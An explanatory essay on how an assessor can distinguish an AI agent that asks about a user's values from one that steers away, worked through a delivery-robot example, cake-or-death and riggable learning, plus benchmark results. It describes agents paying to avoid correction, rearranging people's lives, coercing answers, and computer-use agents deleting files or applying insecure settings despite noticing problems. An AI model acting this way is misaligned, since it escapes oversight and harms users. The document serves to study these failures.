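# Telling an AI that asks about human values from one that avoids the question

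## Asking what people want and avoiding the question

An AI system that acts for someone seldom knows everything that person wants. Writing human values directly into software is hard, so researchers in AI alignment (the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend) have turned to value learning, in which a system learns values from people while it is already in use. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) argues that following its current values can give such a system a motive to interfere with learning later ones.

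An AI that is unsure what people want can get rid of its doubts by finding out, or by arranging matters so that the question never comes up. Either way, an observer sees an agent that used to hesitate and no longer does. Anyone judging which happened, such as an auditor, needs more evidence than that.

### The delivery robot

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a small case of the problem in an article on Arbital, a website of explanatory essays. A robot has to deliver a parcel from a shop. From what it has seen of the user so far, it is 60% confident that she wants the parcel at her home and 40% confident that she wants it at her office. The reward is 1 for the right place and 0 for the wrong one, and nothing else affects the reward. One route to her home passes the restaurant where she is eating lunch. If she sees the robot heading the wrong way, she can say so, and the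 robot will understand her.

Christiano argued that a fairly natural design behaves badly here. A robot that adopts whichever objective best explains her past behaviour, and then maximises it, will take a long detour to avoid the restaurant, because a correction could only lower its score on its current objective.

Suppose the robot has five actions open to it, priced in the same units as the reward:

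- ASK: put the question to the user and deliver where she says. Cost 0.05.
- DETOUR: take a route on which she cannot see and correct the robot, then deliver to her home. Cost 0.02.
- REARRANGE: change her day, say by moving her afternoon meeting to a video call, so that she is at home whichever place she would have chosen. Cost 0.02.
- BLANKET PERMISSION: get her agreement in advance to deliver wherever the robot judges best. No cost.
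- HOLD: keep the parcel until she speaks. Cost 0.10, for the delay.

Asking and taking the detour both come from Christiano's example. The costs and the last three actions were added to it, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short.

The robot faces value ambiguity, a situation in which the objectives an agent considers possible, or the people it serves, disagree about which outcome is better. Its candidate objectives, meaning the set of possible human objectives among which it is uncertain, number only two: parcel at home and parcel at the office. (A second person can produce value ambiguity with no doubt on the robot's side at all. The user wants the parcel at the office, her husband wants it at home, and the robot knows both facts perfectly well.)

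Here, uncertainty reduction means gaining evidence about which candidate objective is right without changing the question itself. Steering away means acting so that an open value question does not arise, or no longer affects the agent's choice. ASK is the clear case of uncertainty reduction, and DETOUR is the clear case of steering away. The other three actions are harder to classify.

### What an answer is worth

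In decision theory, the value of information is the rise in expected utility from knowing a fact before choosing. *The Value of Information and Control*, a section of an online textbook at artint.info, gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. The decision has an expected utility of 77 without knowledge of the weather and 91 with it, so the value of knowing the weather is 14.

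The robot's sum is as short. If it has to choose without hearing from the user, it should go to her home, and it expects a reward of 0.6. If it knew the answer it would always pick the right place and collect 1. So:

value of information = (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1) − max(0.6, 0.4) = 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4

If the robot has confidence p in the home address, the value of the answer is 1 − max(p, 1 − p). This value peaks at 0.5, when the robot has no idea either way, and falls to 0.05 at 95% confidence, where it no longer exceeds the penalty for using ASK.

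This quantity is never negative, because an agent can always ignore what it learns, and it is zero whenever the agent would do the same thing whatever it heard. Suppose the user is distracted and names the right place only eight times in ten. A robot that follows her word expects 0.8, so her answer is worth 0.2, half the value of a reliable one. If she is right only six times in ten, her answer is worth nothing, because the robot does just as well by going to her home regardless.

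With a reliable answer, ASK is worth 0.95 after subtracting the penalty for asking, and HOLD is worth 0.90. DETOUR is worth 0.58, which is less than the ordinary route is worth even if she never looks up from her lunch. An agent that valued information correctly would not choose DETOUR, because the robot gives up 0.02 and also loses a free chance at information worth up to 0.4.

In *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, Shachter and Heckerman (2016) compare the value of clairvoyance, an older name for the price of an answer, with the value of control, which is the most one should pay a hypothetical wizard to set an uncertain variable to its best value. REARRANGE can beat ASK because it sets the variable this way at a smaller penalty to the robot than asking for the answer.

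### Reports and rulings

This arithmetic assumes that one of the two places was right before the robot asked. Often that is true, as when the user knows she ordered the printer paper for the office and the robot doesn't. When she replies, she is reporting an answer that already existed.

Now suppose the parcel holds a reading lamp that she bought on impulse. She has not thought about where it should go, and her habits and other wishes don't determine the answer. The robot asks, she considers for a second, and she says "home". Her reply is a ruling, a human decision that settles a value question. Here, the question had no answer until she decided. She says the same word in both cases, so no one can tell from a transcript which kind of reply the robot received.

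*Human in the Loop!*, by the philosopher Ruth Chang, examines a demanding version of the second case. In what she calls a hard choice, the options can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equally good. She describes such options as "on a par", and her examples include living in the country or the city and having children or devoting oneself to a career. She distinguishes this from uncertainty. On her account, someone who is merely uncertain may flip a coin, as if choosing between two black boxes, but someone facing a hard choice may not. Her claim about uncertainty looks too strong for the robot, which would get 0.5 from flipping a coin and 0.6 from going to the user's home, though it holds at even odds. Her distinction still stands, because more evidence would help the uncertain chooser but not the person whose options are on a par.

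According to Chang, commitment does help. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports her view that committing to an option makes it more valuable. For example, by committing to Harry, one makes him the best person to spend one's life with. People can also drift into an option without committing, and then it stays on a par with the rest. Many philosophers would resist the idea that a decision can create value in this way, but the difference between a report and a ruling does not depend on it. An answer is a ruling if the user had not decided before and now has, even if the answer is only a casual "home, I suppose".

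For questions of this kind, "reducing uncertainty" is a doubtful description of asking. The robot's 60% was supposed to measure how likely it is that home is the right place. If no place is right yet, the figure can only be a forecast of what she will say. The definition of uncertainty reduction also requires that asking leave the matter unchanged, but her answer changes it. ASK may still be the best thing the robot can do, but that would be because it leaves the decision with her, which the figure of 0.4 does not measure.

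Treating "what she would say if asked" as the hidden fact might rescue the description for a lamp, but it works less well for anything people reason their way into, because their answer can depend on how they are asked. In the discussion under Rohin Shah's essay *What is ambitious value learning?*, which concerns learning a person's whole utility function, Shah and a commenter agree that someone who hears one convincing moral argument and misses another could end up with different life goals than if they had heard only the other. The commenter hopes such reversals are rare as long as nobody applies unhelpful pressure from outside. Shah maintains that there is, in principle, a best way to make these judgement calls, but the commenter finds the idea obscure because nobody can describe the standard. If the commenter is right, there is no single fact about what the person would say, and an agent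 that chooses when and how to ask partly determines the answer.

Much of the technical work avoids the difficulty by assumption. In a comment on Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), Christiano says that people usually take the user's values to be fixed before the agent's first action, with her words as evidence of them. On that model, every reply she gives reports values she already has. Armstrong answered that most proposals for value learning break this assumption in practice. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that agents that optimise several objectives at once are also structurally unable to identify options that have no common measure. Such an agent would handle the lamp the same way as the printer paper.

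Chang's remedy is to build systems that recognise hard choices and present them to people. She argues that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par already distorts our values, and she repeats the proposal in an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026). Wang doubts that keeping a human in the loop will be enough in many of the settings where agents have to decide. Both could be right, since what alignment needs may often be unavailable.

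Rulings also give an agent an odd reason not to ask. A comment under Armstrong's post *value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* describes a child who may not take a cookie once his mother has said it is wrong. He knows she will say so if he asks, so he takes it without asking. The commenter calls this stupid and adds that many children and adults reason this way. If his mother's answer only reported whether taking the cookie was wrong, knowing what she would say would already give him a reason not to take it.

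### Counting questions and measuring confidence

Two measures suggest themselves to anyone who wants to separate asking from avoiding, and both are cheap. One is the number of questions the agent puts to people. The other is how confident it is when it acts. The five actions score as follows, supposing that the user's word settles the matter and that, under REARRANGE, being at home makes home the right address:

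| Action | Questions put to the user | Robot's confidence in the address at delivery |
|---|---|---|
| ASK | 1 | 100% |
| DETOUR | 0 | 60% |
| REARRANGE | 0 | 100% |
| BLANKET PERMISSION | 1 | 60% |
| HOLD | 0 | 100% |

HOLD and REARRANGE have identical scores on both measures, so using the measures together cannot tell them apart. In HOLD the robot waited for the user to decide, while in REARRANGE it moved her around so that her decision made no difference.

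Counting questions also fails in another way. ASK and BLANKET PERMISSION each involve one question, but the robot learns nothing about where she wants the parcel from "yes, use your judgement". It would have delivered to her home without asking and still does after her answer, so by the rule given earlier the information is worth zero. Armstrong adds in his cake-or-death post that an AI system could ask selectively, to get the results it wants, and keep quiet about the key issues. In the comments on his 2016 post, he discusses Christiano's robot and supposes that the trip to the office uses more energy. If the robot's rule is that whatever the human says when asked is right, it will ask, and it will force her to say "home delivery" if it can. That robot scores one question and 100% confidence, the same as an honest ASK.

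Confidence is no better a guide, and an experiment illustrates this. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained agents whose only task was to keep some measure of unpredictability low. One test world has an empty room and a busy one, where two particles drift until the agent stops them by "tagging" them. The agent sees only a small area around itself. When rewarded for predictable observations, it often hid in the empty room. When rewarded for gaining information about the state of the world, it went looking for the particles and watched them. The researchers' own method rewarded it for keeping its beliefs concentrated on the same few states over time, and that agent found the particles and stopped them.

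Hiding, watching and stopping correspond rather closely to DETOUR, ASK and REARRANGE. Each of the three agents reduced some uncertainty, and an assessor who saw only that the measured uncertainty had fallen could not tell which agents had learned anything. The third agent is harder to classify because it both watched and stopped. Rhinehart and colleagues illustrate its objective with a goat that has wandered out of view. The agent finds the goat, then builds a fence around it. They reasonably regard this as a success, since they wanted agents that gain control of their surroundings. Particles and goats have no say in where they ought to be, so the comparison with a person's wishes is only an analogy, but it suggests that an agent driven to reduce uncertainty can begin with honest inquiry and then keep the answer from changing.

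An assessor also can't rely only on sorting actions into those that inform and those that interfere. As the artint.info textbook notes, most actions both provide information and affect the world more directly. Even ASK has a direct effect, because it interrupts the user's lunch.

### Four tests

An assessor therefore has to look at how the action affected the question and the people with a stake in it. She can check whether the action gathered information about what the user wanted or changed the outcome that the information would have been about. She can also check which choices the action closed off, and for whom. Finally, she can look for counterfactual endorsement, the approval that the people affected would give under stated conditions, whether or not anyone asked them, and for consent, an actual, informed and revocable agreement by someone entitled to give it.

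## Establishing that a value question was open and that the agent noticed it

An agent that never noticed a value question cannot have deliberately avoided it. Suppose the delivery robot's address book lists only the user's home, and the robot takes a side street because of roadworks. The user doesn't see it pass, so she can't redirect it, and the parcel goes to the wrong place. An onlooker could not distinguish this case from DETOUR, but here the robot has only made a mistake. Before running any of the four tests, an assessor has to establish that a value question was open and that the agent knew about it.

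### What has to be on record

For the delivery robot, she needs five facts:

- The decision point, meaning the moment at which the robot committed itself to a route.
- The actions open to it at that moment, from ASK to HOLD.
- The candidate objectives, which were the two addresses.
- Whether those candidates disagreed about the actions, as they did here.
- Whether the robot could have reached a person, as it could by choosing ASK.

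The assessor can list candidate objectives herself, and if they would lead to different actions, the question was open. To show that the agent noticed, she needs to know which candidates the agent was considering at the time.

She also needs to know what the agent could have looked up. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when its wording and the available context together don't settle one intended sequence of actions. By this definition, whether a request is underspecified can change from day to day. "Bring me the parcel" is clear enough if the robot can read the user's calendar and it shows that the user will be home all day.

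### When candidate objectives disagree

An agent can be unsure what someone wants without facing an open question, because its candidate objectives may all favour the same action. Suppose the robot has another parcel for the user and considers three things she might care about. She may want it soon, she may want to carry it as little as possible, or she may want to keep it out of her husband's sight because it is his birthday present. Her husband is away on Monday and at home on Tuesday. The robot scores the two deliveries like this:

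| Candidate objective | Probability | Home, Monday | Home, Tuesday | Office, either day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get it soon | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Carry it as little as possible | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Keep it from her husband | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

On Monday, home scores higher than the office in every row, with an expected score of 0.91 against 0.41. Learning which objective is right would not change the robot's choice, so the information is worth zero. An assessor would be wrong to fault the robot for not asking that day.

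On Tuesday the bottom row favours the office. Without an answer the robot should still go to her home, where it expects 0.75. If it knew the right objective it would expect more:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.89

The answer is therefore worth 0.14, well above the 0.05 lost by asking. The question opened because her husband returned, since the robot is as unsure of her wishes on Tuesday as it was on Monday.

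### Detecting the disagreement

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues described a version of this problem in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), calling it "inductive ambiguity identification". They wanted learning systems that recognise when their training data does not settle a new case, and that consult a person only then. They illustrated the problem with an old story, which they call a parable, about a US army network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well because every Soviet picture was taken on a sunny day and every American one on a cloudy day, so it could sort them by brightness.

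One partial remedy they discuss is "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning. A KWIK learner keeps all the hypotheses that still fit its data and answers only when those hypotheses agree. If "tank type" and "brightness" both fit, they give different labels to a bright picture of an American tank, so the learner asks a person to label it. A delivery robot built this way would deliver without asking on Monday and ask on Tuesday.

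Taylor and colleagues point out that efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, and that the useful guarantees require one hypothesis in the set to be correct. That requirement matters most to an assessor. If the birthday present is missing from the robot's list, both remaining candidates favour home on Tuesday and the learner detects no ambiguity. When such a detector finds no ambiguity, the assessor can conclude only that the agent's own candidates agreed.

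Newer work estimates how many readings of an instruction remain plausible. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), a robot arm samples ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes it in words. A vision-language model (one that handles both images and text) then judges which outcomes fit the instruction, with "none of the above" as an option. Such models tend to be overconfident, so the researchers set the cut-off by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses cases with known answers to decide which options to keep. They aimed to keep all the correct options at least 85% of the time. If only one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the user what she meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct its movements and learns from the corrections.

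One instruction is to put a block in the hole on the side of the user's dominant hand. When every sampled movement uses the right-hand hole, a model with no further guidance tends to choose that hole and overlook the possibility that the user is left-handed. Yuan and colleagues reduced this error by having the model first list the user's possible intentions, with a probability for each. Prompting the model to reason step by step worked less well, and often led it to ask a question almost every time. In a cup-sorting task, an uncalibrated checker raised the robot's success rate by 45% on clear instructions but only 15% on ambiguous ones. Calibrating the checker and letting the robot ask questions added another 15% on ambiguous instructions.

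The surviving options are the kind of record an assessor needs, because they show whether the agent was still considering more than one interpretation when it acted. The 85% figure holds only for situations like those in the calibration data, which in this study came from 80 starting scenes and instructions.

Another approach is to estimate how much the agent would learn from asking a question. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a kitchen robot that keeps a probability for each dish its partner might be making. The robot measures its uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one dish is certain and highest when all are equally likely. It asks when entropy exceeds a threshold set by how disruptive an interruption would be, which is high just after a question and then falls steadily. It chooses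 the question whose answer it expects to lower entropy the most.

Entropy measures doubt about the objective whether or not the doubt affects the choice. For the birthday parcel it is about 1.49 bits on both days, so an entropy rule that prompts the robot to ask on Tuesday also prompts it to ask on Monday. Entropy can also favour the wrong question. Given the robot's probabilities, "Are you in a hurry for it?" should remove 1 bit of uncertainty, and "Do you want to keep it from your husband?" only 0.72. But the answer about the hurry never changes where the parcel should go. Even if she is in no hurry, home scores 0.60 on Tuesday and the office 0.52. The question about her husband is worth the full 0.14. An agent could therefore ask the more informative question and leave the value question unresolved. This matters less in a kitchen, since different dishes usually need different ingredients.

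Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, score a question by how much more probable the correct answer becomes once a model has seen the user's reply. This comes closer to measuring how useful a question is. But the method requires a correct answer to compare with, so it cannot score a question about the reading lamp, whose place was undecided until the user settled it.

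All of these methods look for something the user knows and the agent doesn't, so they can miss the case in which she and her husband want the parcel in different places and have both said so. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, propose a separate detector for each source of difficulty. They would detect a conflict between values by checking whether reward scores for separate objectives, such as helpfulness and safety, rank the responses differently. They would detect a disagreement between people by comparing the preferences of different groups, and missing information by looking for unstated facts on which a safe answer depends. They also tried 91 invented prompts on four models and judged that 13.7% of the 364 responses handled the difficulty properly, or 27.2% counting partial successes. They offer this as a demonstration, and the set is too small and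 artificial to show much about how often models fail in ordinary use.

### How often agents go ahead anyway

*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on agents that act. It tests computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by mouse and keyboard, for "blind goal-directedness", a tendency to pursue a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. Its 90 tasks cover three patterns, with 30 tasks each: failing to take account of context, making assumptions under ambiguity, and pursuing contradictory or impossible goals. In one ambiguous task, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder holds two scripts. Agents often guessed from the file names and ran a script that deleted all the files.

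A language model judged each run on two points: whether the agent set out to do the undesired thing, and whether it finished. On 48 runs that people had also labelled, the judge agreed with them 93.75% of the time. Results for the nine models were as follows:

| Pattern | Set out to do it | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of contextual reasoning | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Assumptions under ambiguity | 74.0% | 42.6% |
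| Contradictory or infeasible goals | 87.4% | 28.9% |
| All tasks | 80.8% | 41.3% |

On the ambiguous tasks, the rate of setting out ranged from 56.7% for Claude Opus 4 to 90.0% for DeepSeek-R1. These models are now old. Shayegani and colleagues also refined the tasks in pilot runs until they reliably provoked the behaviour, so the rates show how agents handle traps, which are presumably less common in ordinary work. Because the agents ended a task by declaring it done or failed, the study measured going ahead when they should have stopped more than it measured failing to ask.

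*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents asked for clarification, using recent models including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It used seven versions of each of 48 computing tasks: one complete, and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. The study ran five models in four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its context and carries out its tool calls), for 20,160 runs in all. Across the six incomplete versions, agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw.

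The problem was hardest to see when constraints were unclear. Agents finished nearly as many tasks as they did with complete instructions, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 percentage points, and agents seldom asked about them. When the constraint was missing, every run that finished the task violated it. Some of those agents may have had no sign that a constraint existed, so an assessor should hesitate to say that they ignored a question. The ambiguous version is a fairer test because the agents could see the doubtful wording. They succeeded in 33.7% of runs with that version, compared with 76.5% with complete instructions.

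The rate of asking also varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models, mostly because of NullClaw. An assessor can't infer from a model's name whether it will raise a question, so she has to test it in the harness the operator uses.

Training can make agents ask more often. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that learned to ask for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions in one test set, and that judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, including those with clear instructions. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed a good deal in how well they judged whether to ask. Prompting seems to be a poor substitute for training, since Li and colleagues found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Test designers have begun to account for excessive asking. HiL-Bench, a benchmark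 described in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), penalises agents for it as well as for failing to ask when they should.

Asking more questions doesn't always help a model learn what someone wants, either. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave language models planning puzzles in which a person had stated only some of her goals. The models also saw the plan she expected, which contained clues to the rest. None of them asked a question unprompted, though the prompt did little to invite questions because it told them to name the goals. When the researchers had the models question another language model standing in for the person, one model's rate of fully correct answers on block-stacking puzzles rose from 13% to 42%. Another model's rate on puzzles about planetary rovers fell from 52% to 37%. The stand-in sometimes gave false answers, and the models listed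 goals the person didn't have more often after asking than before.

### Why no question came

An agent that meets an open value question and doesn't ask about it may not have noticed the question, or may have noticed it and judged the matter too small to ask about. It may also have noticed the question and avoided the answer, and only this third case counts as steering away.

Judging a question too small can be perfectly reasonable. If the robot puts the chance of a birthday present at 5%, the answer on Tuesday is worth 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035, less than the 0.05 that asking costs, and it should simply deliver to her home. That explanation also makes a prediction. Suppose a spoiled surprise would score −1 instead of 0. The answer is now worth 0.05 × 1.7 = 0.085, and a robot that had been weighing costs should begin to ask. The explanations part company on other evidence too:

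| Evidence | Not noticed | Judged too small | Avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate objectives in the agent's records | One, or several that agree | Several that disagree | Several that disagree |
| Someone points out the ambiguity | Agent asks, if the answer is worth the cost | No change | No change |
| A wrong choice becomes more costly | No change | Agent starts to ask | No change, or more effort to escape correction |
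| The user can correct the agent for free | Agent keeps to the ordinary route | Agent keeps to the ordinary route | Agent pays to prevent the correction |

The bottom row distinguishes avoidance most clearly, because a robot that hasn't noticed the question, or thinks it trivial, has no reason to give up 0.02 on a detour. The assessor still has to rule out innocent reasons for the detour, such as the roadworks.

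*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tried versions of some of these comparisons on current coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, using 69 families of tasks in which the agents manage live computer systems. The instructions varied in how clearly they gave the intent and the target, and in how much damage a mistake could do. Between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary on what the agent should touch, and agents were hardly less likely to act when there were signs that a mistake could do more damage. This is evidence against the agents weighing the stakes sensibly, and it is consistent with their not having noticed the ambiguity. Experiments could also test this by varying how burdensome it is to ask, which would be more informative than counting how often agents ask in the field.

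But models often don't ask even when they can recognise an ambiguity. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten language models on 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", a part that several actresses have taken. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80% of the time. When simply given the questions, they nearly always answered, and even the model that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Some of that recognition reflects a bias towards calling questions ambiguous, because most of the models were worse at recognising clear ones. The models are also old, and the questions concern facts rather than values. But the gap between recognising and asking is large, and an assessor can copy the method by replaying an agent's decision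 point and asking it whether the instruction was clear. If it says no, it was able to see the problem, though it may not have seen it at the time. If it says yes, that is better evidence that it missed the ambiguity. GPT-4 recognised only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous questions, which largely explains why it didn't ask about them.

An agent's written reasoning can provide evidence from closer to the moment it acted. Shayegani and colleagues describe an agent based on o4-mini that was told to open a folder to every user of the computer. It wrote that this was insecure, named a safer setting and then applied the insecure one. Another agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, noted that a 20,000-gigabyte partition would not fit on a 54-gigabyte disk but went ahead because the user had asked for it. Both agents noticed a problem, but these cases don't show avoidance because neither agent gave anything up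 to escape a correction. They do show that an agent's actions can depart from its reasoning, which is a reason for caution in treating the reasoning as a full account of why it acted.

Many of these failures may come from habit. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) observes that developers train language models mainly to answer, and much less to judge when they need to ask. Su and Cardie suggest that models learn to hide what they recognise when showing it earns no reward. If they are right, the training produced something like avoidance even though the model never decided to do without the user's answer. The three explanations don't cover this case well. An assessor who finds it should probably examine the developer's choice of rewards before looking for a motive in the agent.

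An agent can also fail to notice because it didn't look. The agents that chose a script by its name could have read both files, and would then have known that the choice mattered. If an assessor sets the decision point when an agent ran the script, she will find one candidate in its records and conclude that it noticed nothing. She should set it earlier, when the agent chose without reading the files, and ask whether reading them would have had any drawback.

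## Testing whether the agent's choices shift the answer it expects

An agent that values information correctly never gives up reward to avoid it. If a robot gives up reward to keep away from its user, the way it scores its own future makes it count her answer as a loss. The fault may be in the objective it uses to judge a correction, or in the rule it uses to turn her words into an objective.

### How a robot scores a correction

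Suppose the delivery robot, still 60% confident in the home address, will go wherever the user says if she sees it passing the restaurant. Leaving the costs of the actions aside, whether the robot wants her to see it depends on how it values the delivery it will make after she has spoken:

| What the robot counts as success | Meeting her | Avoiding her | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its best guess (home) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 to avoid her |
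| Its current mixture (0.6 for home, 0.4 for the office) | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.08 to avoid her |
| Whatever she actually wants | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 to meet her |

The best-guess robot is the design Christiano warned about. The mixture robot stays uncertain but still prefers to avoid her, because it values an office delivery at today's 0.4 even in the case where she has just told it the office is right. If its confidence in home is p, and p is at least one half, it would give up as much as (1 − p)(2p − 1) in value to avoid her. That amount is zero at even odds, peaks at 0.125 when p is 75%, and is never negative, so the mixture robot never has a reason to seek her out. A robot has a reason to seek her out only if it treats her wish as a fact it can learn.

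DETOUR costs 0.02, so the best-guess robot and the mixture robot would both choose it. (A detour costing 0.10 would separate them.)

Christiano's article on Arbital offers two repairs. The first gives the robot a fixed definition of what is valuable: the expected utility given all its observations, past and future. A robot that counts only past observations has the original fault. The second repair relies on the user's views about the robot's conduct. She would obviously say no if asked whether the robot should avoid her so that she can't correct it, and the robot can learn this as it learns her other preferences. Christiano finds the fixed definition more attractive in principle but harder to apply to a robot that can't compute all the probabilities. A robot with the second repair may go past its user's table only because it has learned a rule about restaurants and routes, so an assessor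 should also test it where the rule doesn't obviously apply.

The 1.00 in the bottom row assumes that the robot values learning and that it learns what the user really wants by meeting her. Neth (2025) questions both assumptions in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, a critique of the Off-Switch Game, which is a model in which AI agents always defer to people because they are uncertain about people's preferences. He argues that an agent might not value learning, and that even one that does might not be certain to learn our actual preferences.

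Armstrong proposed making the agent indifferent instead. When someone replaces its objective, the design adds a constant that exactly offsets what the agent expects to gain or lose by the change. A best-guess robot with this compensation expects 1.0 whether or not the user corrects it, so it gains nothing from a detour. But it also wouldn't give up any reward to ask her, and Armstrong accepts that such an agent would sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. An assessor who sees no avoidance therefore can't conclude that the agent wants to know the answer.

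### Cake or death

Treating the user's wish as something to learn is not enough if the agent learns it in the wrong way. The standard illustration, a deliberately silly one, comes from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent thinks it equally likely that it ought to bake cakes or to cause deaths. It can produce one cake or three deaths. Before doing either, it may ask its programmer without penalty, and her answer will settle which it ought to do.

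Suppose the agent scores outcomes by its current mixture, so that a cake and a death are each worth 0.5. If it asks, it will make either one cake (worth 0.5) or three deaths (worth 1.5), for an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths and score 1.5. So it doesn't ask, which is the same mistake the mixture robot makes, but with larger numbers.

*Cake, or death!*, the post that introduced the problem, fixes the mistake by scoring each outcome with the objective the agent will hold in that outcome. If the agent hears "cake", it makes one cake, which it values at 1. If it hears "death", it causes three deaths, which it values at 3. Asking is then worth 2 on average, compared with 1.5 for not asking, so the agent asks.

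The problem returns if the agent can predict the reply. Suppose it knows the programmer will answer "cake". If it asks, it will certainly make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays split 50–50 between the two objectives and three deaths are still worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5, so the agent would give up as much as 1.5 in expected value to hear the word "cake".

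The agent's probabilities change when it hears the answer but not when it works out what the answer would be, like the child who takes the cookie because he hasn't yet asked his mother. A commenter on the post observes that the problem seems to go away if each possible world includes what the programmer would say if asked. Then an agent that knew she would say "cake" would already know it should bake one.

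Armstrong's condition for ruling this out is that no action may change the expected probability of any objective. For every action a and every candidate objective u:

expected P(u is correct, after a) = P(u is correct now)

He calls this "conservation of expected ethics". It copies the rule in probability that nobody can expect evidence to move their beliefs in a particular direction. Asking can still move the probability of "cake" from 0.5 to 0 or 1, provided the agent thinks both outcomes are equally likely. In *value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* he restates the condition as a comparison between any two actions, since doing nothing is also an action. That version is easier for an assessor to use, because she can compare what the agent did with something else it could have done.

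An agent can meet the condition and still actively seek an answer. *learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing later work on the subject, gives the example of a tossed coin that decides the agent's objective. Looking at the coin leaves the expected probability of heads at one half and cuts the variance from 1/4 to 0. Setting the coin to heads changes the expected probability. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robots whose influence on people is meant to be like looking at the coin. They choose actions that lead a person into situations where her behaviour reveals more about her goal. The delivery robot could do this by stopping where the roads to home and office divide, and it meets the condition as long as stopping there doesn't affect which way she points.

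Rules that sound sensible can fail this test. In another example from *learning and manipulating learning*, an AI questions two guards, one of whom always lies. Once it is 99% sure which guard tells the truth, it accepts that guard's word on whether people prefer cake or death. If the AI is 98% sure and expects the guard to say "cake", but death would be much easier to provide, it does better to stop investigating, or to get control of the guard before reaching 99%. An assessor who finds a cut-off like this in an agent's design should look closely at what the agent does just below it.

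Rewarding the agent for asking does not guarantee that it will ask. Armstrong thinks it may be wise to build agents that actively seek out their values, at least early on, but he notes that such an agent will sometimes try to avoid learning something. For example, it might expect the next person to contradict the people it has already consulted, which would make it unlearn values it was rewarded for learning.

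The condition also has a gap. Suppose the agent can make three of one option, cake or death, but only one of the other, and will find out which is easier to make before it has to choose. Its expected value is 1.5. If a reliable person tells it that the right option is the hard one, its expected value falls to 1, so it would rather not hear this. Yet the remark leaves the probabilities of cake and death at 0.5 each, so the condition still holds. Armstrong proposes requiring the condition to hold given any further fact as well, such as that cakes are hard to make, but he isn't sure that such a strong requirement would be useful. An assessor should therefore compare the probabilities case by case as well as overall.

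### The child who asks a parent

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines these ideas formally. A reward function scores each complete history, meaning everything an agent did and observed. A learning process is any rule that takes a complete history and assigns a probability to each possible reward function.

A learning process is riggable if the agent can shift its expected result by its own choice of actions, and unriggable if it can't. Write π for the agent's policy, h for a complete history and R for the reward function. The process is unriggable when

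Σ P(h | π) × (average R given h), summed over all h,

comes to the same thing for every policy π, and continues to do so from each later point in the history.

A process is uninfluenceable if the objective learned depends only on facts outside the agent's control. Write μ for the environment, which includes those facts. Then

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over all μ.

The agent learns from its history which environment it is in, and the environment alone determines the reward function. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

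Their example is a child who can't decide between becoming a banker, which brings a reward of 10, and a doctor, which brings 1. She will ask one parent, and the answer will settle it. What kind of learning process this is depends on what she believes about her parents:

| The child's belief | Chance of "banker" from her mother | Chance of "banker" from her father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
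| They agree, and either career is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each may say either, independently and with equal chances | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Her mother will say banker and her father doctor | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

In the bottom row the child learns nothing, because she picks her career by picking a parent. In the middle row she can't change the odds, but if her parents disagree, her choice of parent still decides her career.

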